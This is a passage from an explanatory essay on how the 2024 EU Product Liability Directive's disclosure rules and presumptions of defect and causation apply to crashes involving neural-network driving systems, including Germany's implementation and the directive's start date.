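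Many European courts require stronger proof than the American standard does. In the explanatory recitals to a new law on defective products, the Council of the European Union (2024) notes that national standards often call for "a high degree of probability". The law lowers this standard for some claims and gives claimants access to more of the evidence.

### Disclosure under the new EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, whether or not they were careless. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

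Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant must then hand over the relevant evidence it has, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present complicated evidence in an understandable form. Defendants can obtain evidence from claimants in the same way.

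According to the recitals, disclosure can include new documents that the defendant compiles from existing evidence. In the low-sun case, the occupants of the stopped vehicle might therefore obtain a count of low-sun images in the training data, which would be more useful to them than ten million unsorted pictures. They might also ask for the alarm threshold and the results of a replay, though it is less clear that a court could order the manufacturer to run new experiments. A court also cannot order disclosure of images the car never saved.

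Germany's version goes further. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities. For trade secrets, the court can appoint an independent expert to examine source code or training data, and the other side has access only through its lawyers. Germany's upper house proposed an explicit ban on broad requests made in the hope of finding something useful, but parliament did not adopt it.

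### When a court must presume a defect or a cause

Article 10 lets the claimant prove one fact and have the court presume another. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use

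The recitals extend the safety-rule presumption to products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation, so a manufacturer cannot benefit from leaving out a required recorder. The presumption does not obviously cover a recorder that was present but lost its data in the crash. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A car driving into a stopped vehicle may look like an equally obvious one, but the manufacturer could reply that the driver was supposed to be watching.

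Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If the low-sun car's monitor is defective because it cannot recognise glare, damage from a collision without a warning seems to be of that kind. The directive also requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and a runtime monitor has that purpose, much like the smoke alarm in the recitals.

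The most important presumption for neural networks applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the claimant, despite disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes causation hard to prove. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage. If the only evidence puts PN between 40% and 100%, courts could reasonably disagree on whether it is enough.

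The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. The manufacturer of the low-sun car could try to show that the driver was asleep and would have missed any warning. Showing only that he was careless would not reduce what it owes the people in the other vehicle, because a third party's fault does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. If the careless driver himself claimed compensation, a court could reduce or refuse it.

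A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be difficult to use for glare, which engineers have long known about. A claimant cannot prove a defect merely by pointing to a later update that works better. If a retrained network detects the vehicle, that would therefore help establish the cause but would not be enough to prove a defect.

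### The start date

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* and many other summaries say "after 9 December". That wording left a one-day gap, because the 1985 directive covers only products from before 9 December. A correction published on 7 May 2026 closed the gap.

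A car sold in 2025 normally falls under the old directive even if it crashes in 2028, and the two sets of rules will operate side by side for about ten years, as The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out. However, a substantial modification makes a product count as new, and under the recitals, a software update can be such a modification. A large update to a driving system could therefore bring an older car under the new rules, but a court would have to decide whether the change was substantial.

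Member states had until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and some were late in preparing. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June 2026. Germany published its act on 27 October. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the government said it would meet the deadline.

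### Should the claimant's burden be lighter?

The main argument for the presumptions is that the manufacturer knows far more about the product than the person injured by it. If the occupants of the stopped vehicle in the low-sun case had to prove causation to the usual standard, they might have a right to compensation but no practical way to obtain it. The presumptions also give manufacturers a reason to keep good records, since a company that can replay a crash accurately has the best chance of rebutting a false claim.

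Jones Day, a law firm that writes for businesses, objects that the presumptions might significantly erode the principle that claimants must prove their case. This concern is reasonable because the presumption for complex cases matters most when nobody can explain the network's error, and the manufacturer may then be no more able to disprove a causal link than the claimant is to prove it. The right to rebut the presumption helps little in such cases, and some manufacturers will pay for crashes their products did not cause. If this makes them withdraw a system that prevents more crashes than it causes, the public is worse off too. Nobody knows how often this will happen, because the rules are too new for any court to have applied them to a driving network.

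Disclosure is easier to defend than the presumption for complex cases, because it adds evidence instead of lowering the amount of evidence required. Courts should probably rely mainly on disclosure when the car kept its sensor data. The presumption is more justified if the manufacturer chose not to record the data that would have settled the matter than if a fire destroyed them, but Article 10 does not make this distinction explicitly and leaves the court to consider "all the relevant circumstances of the case".
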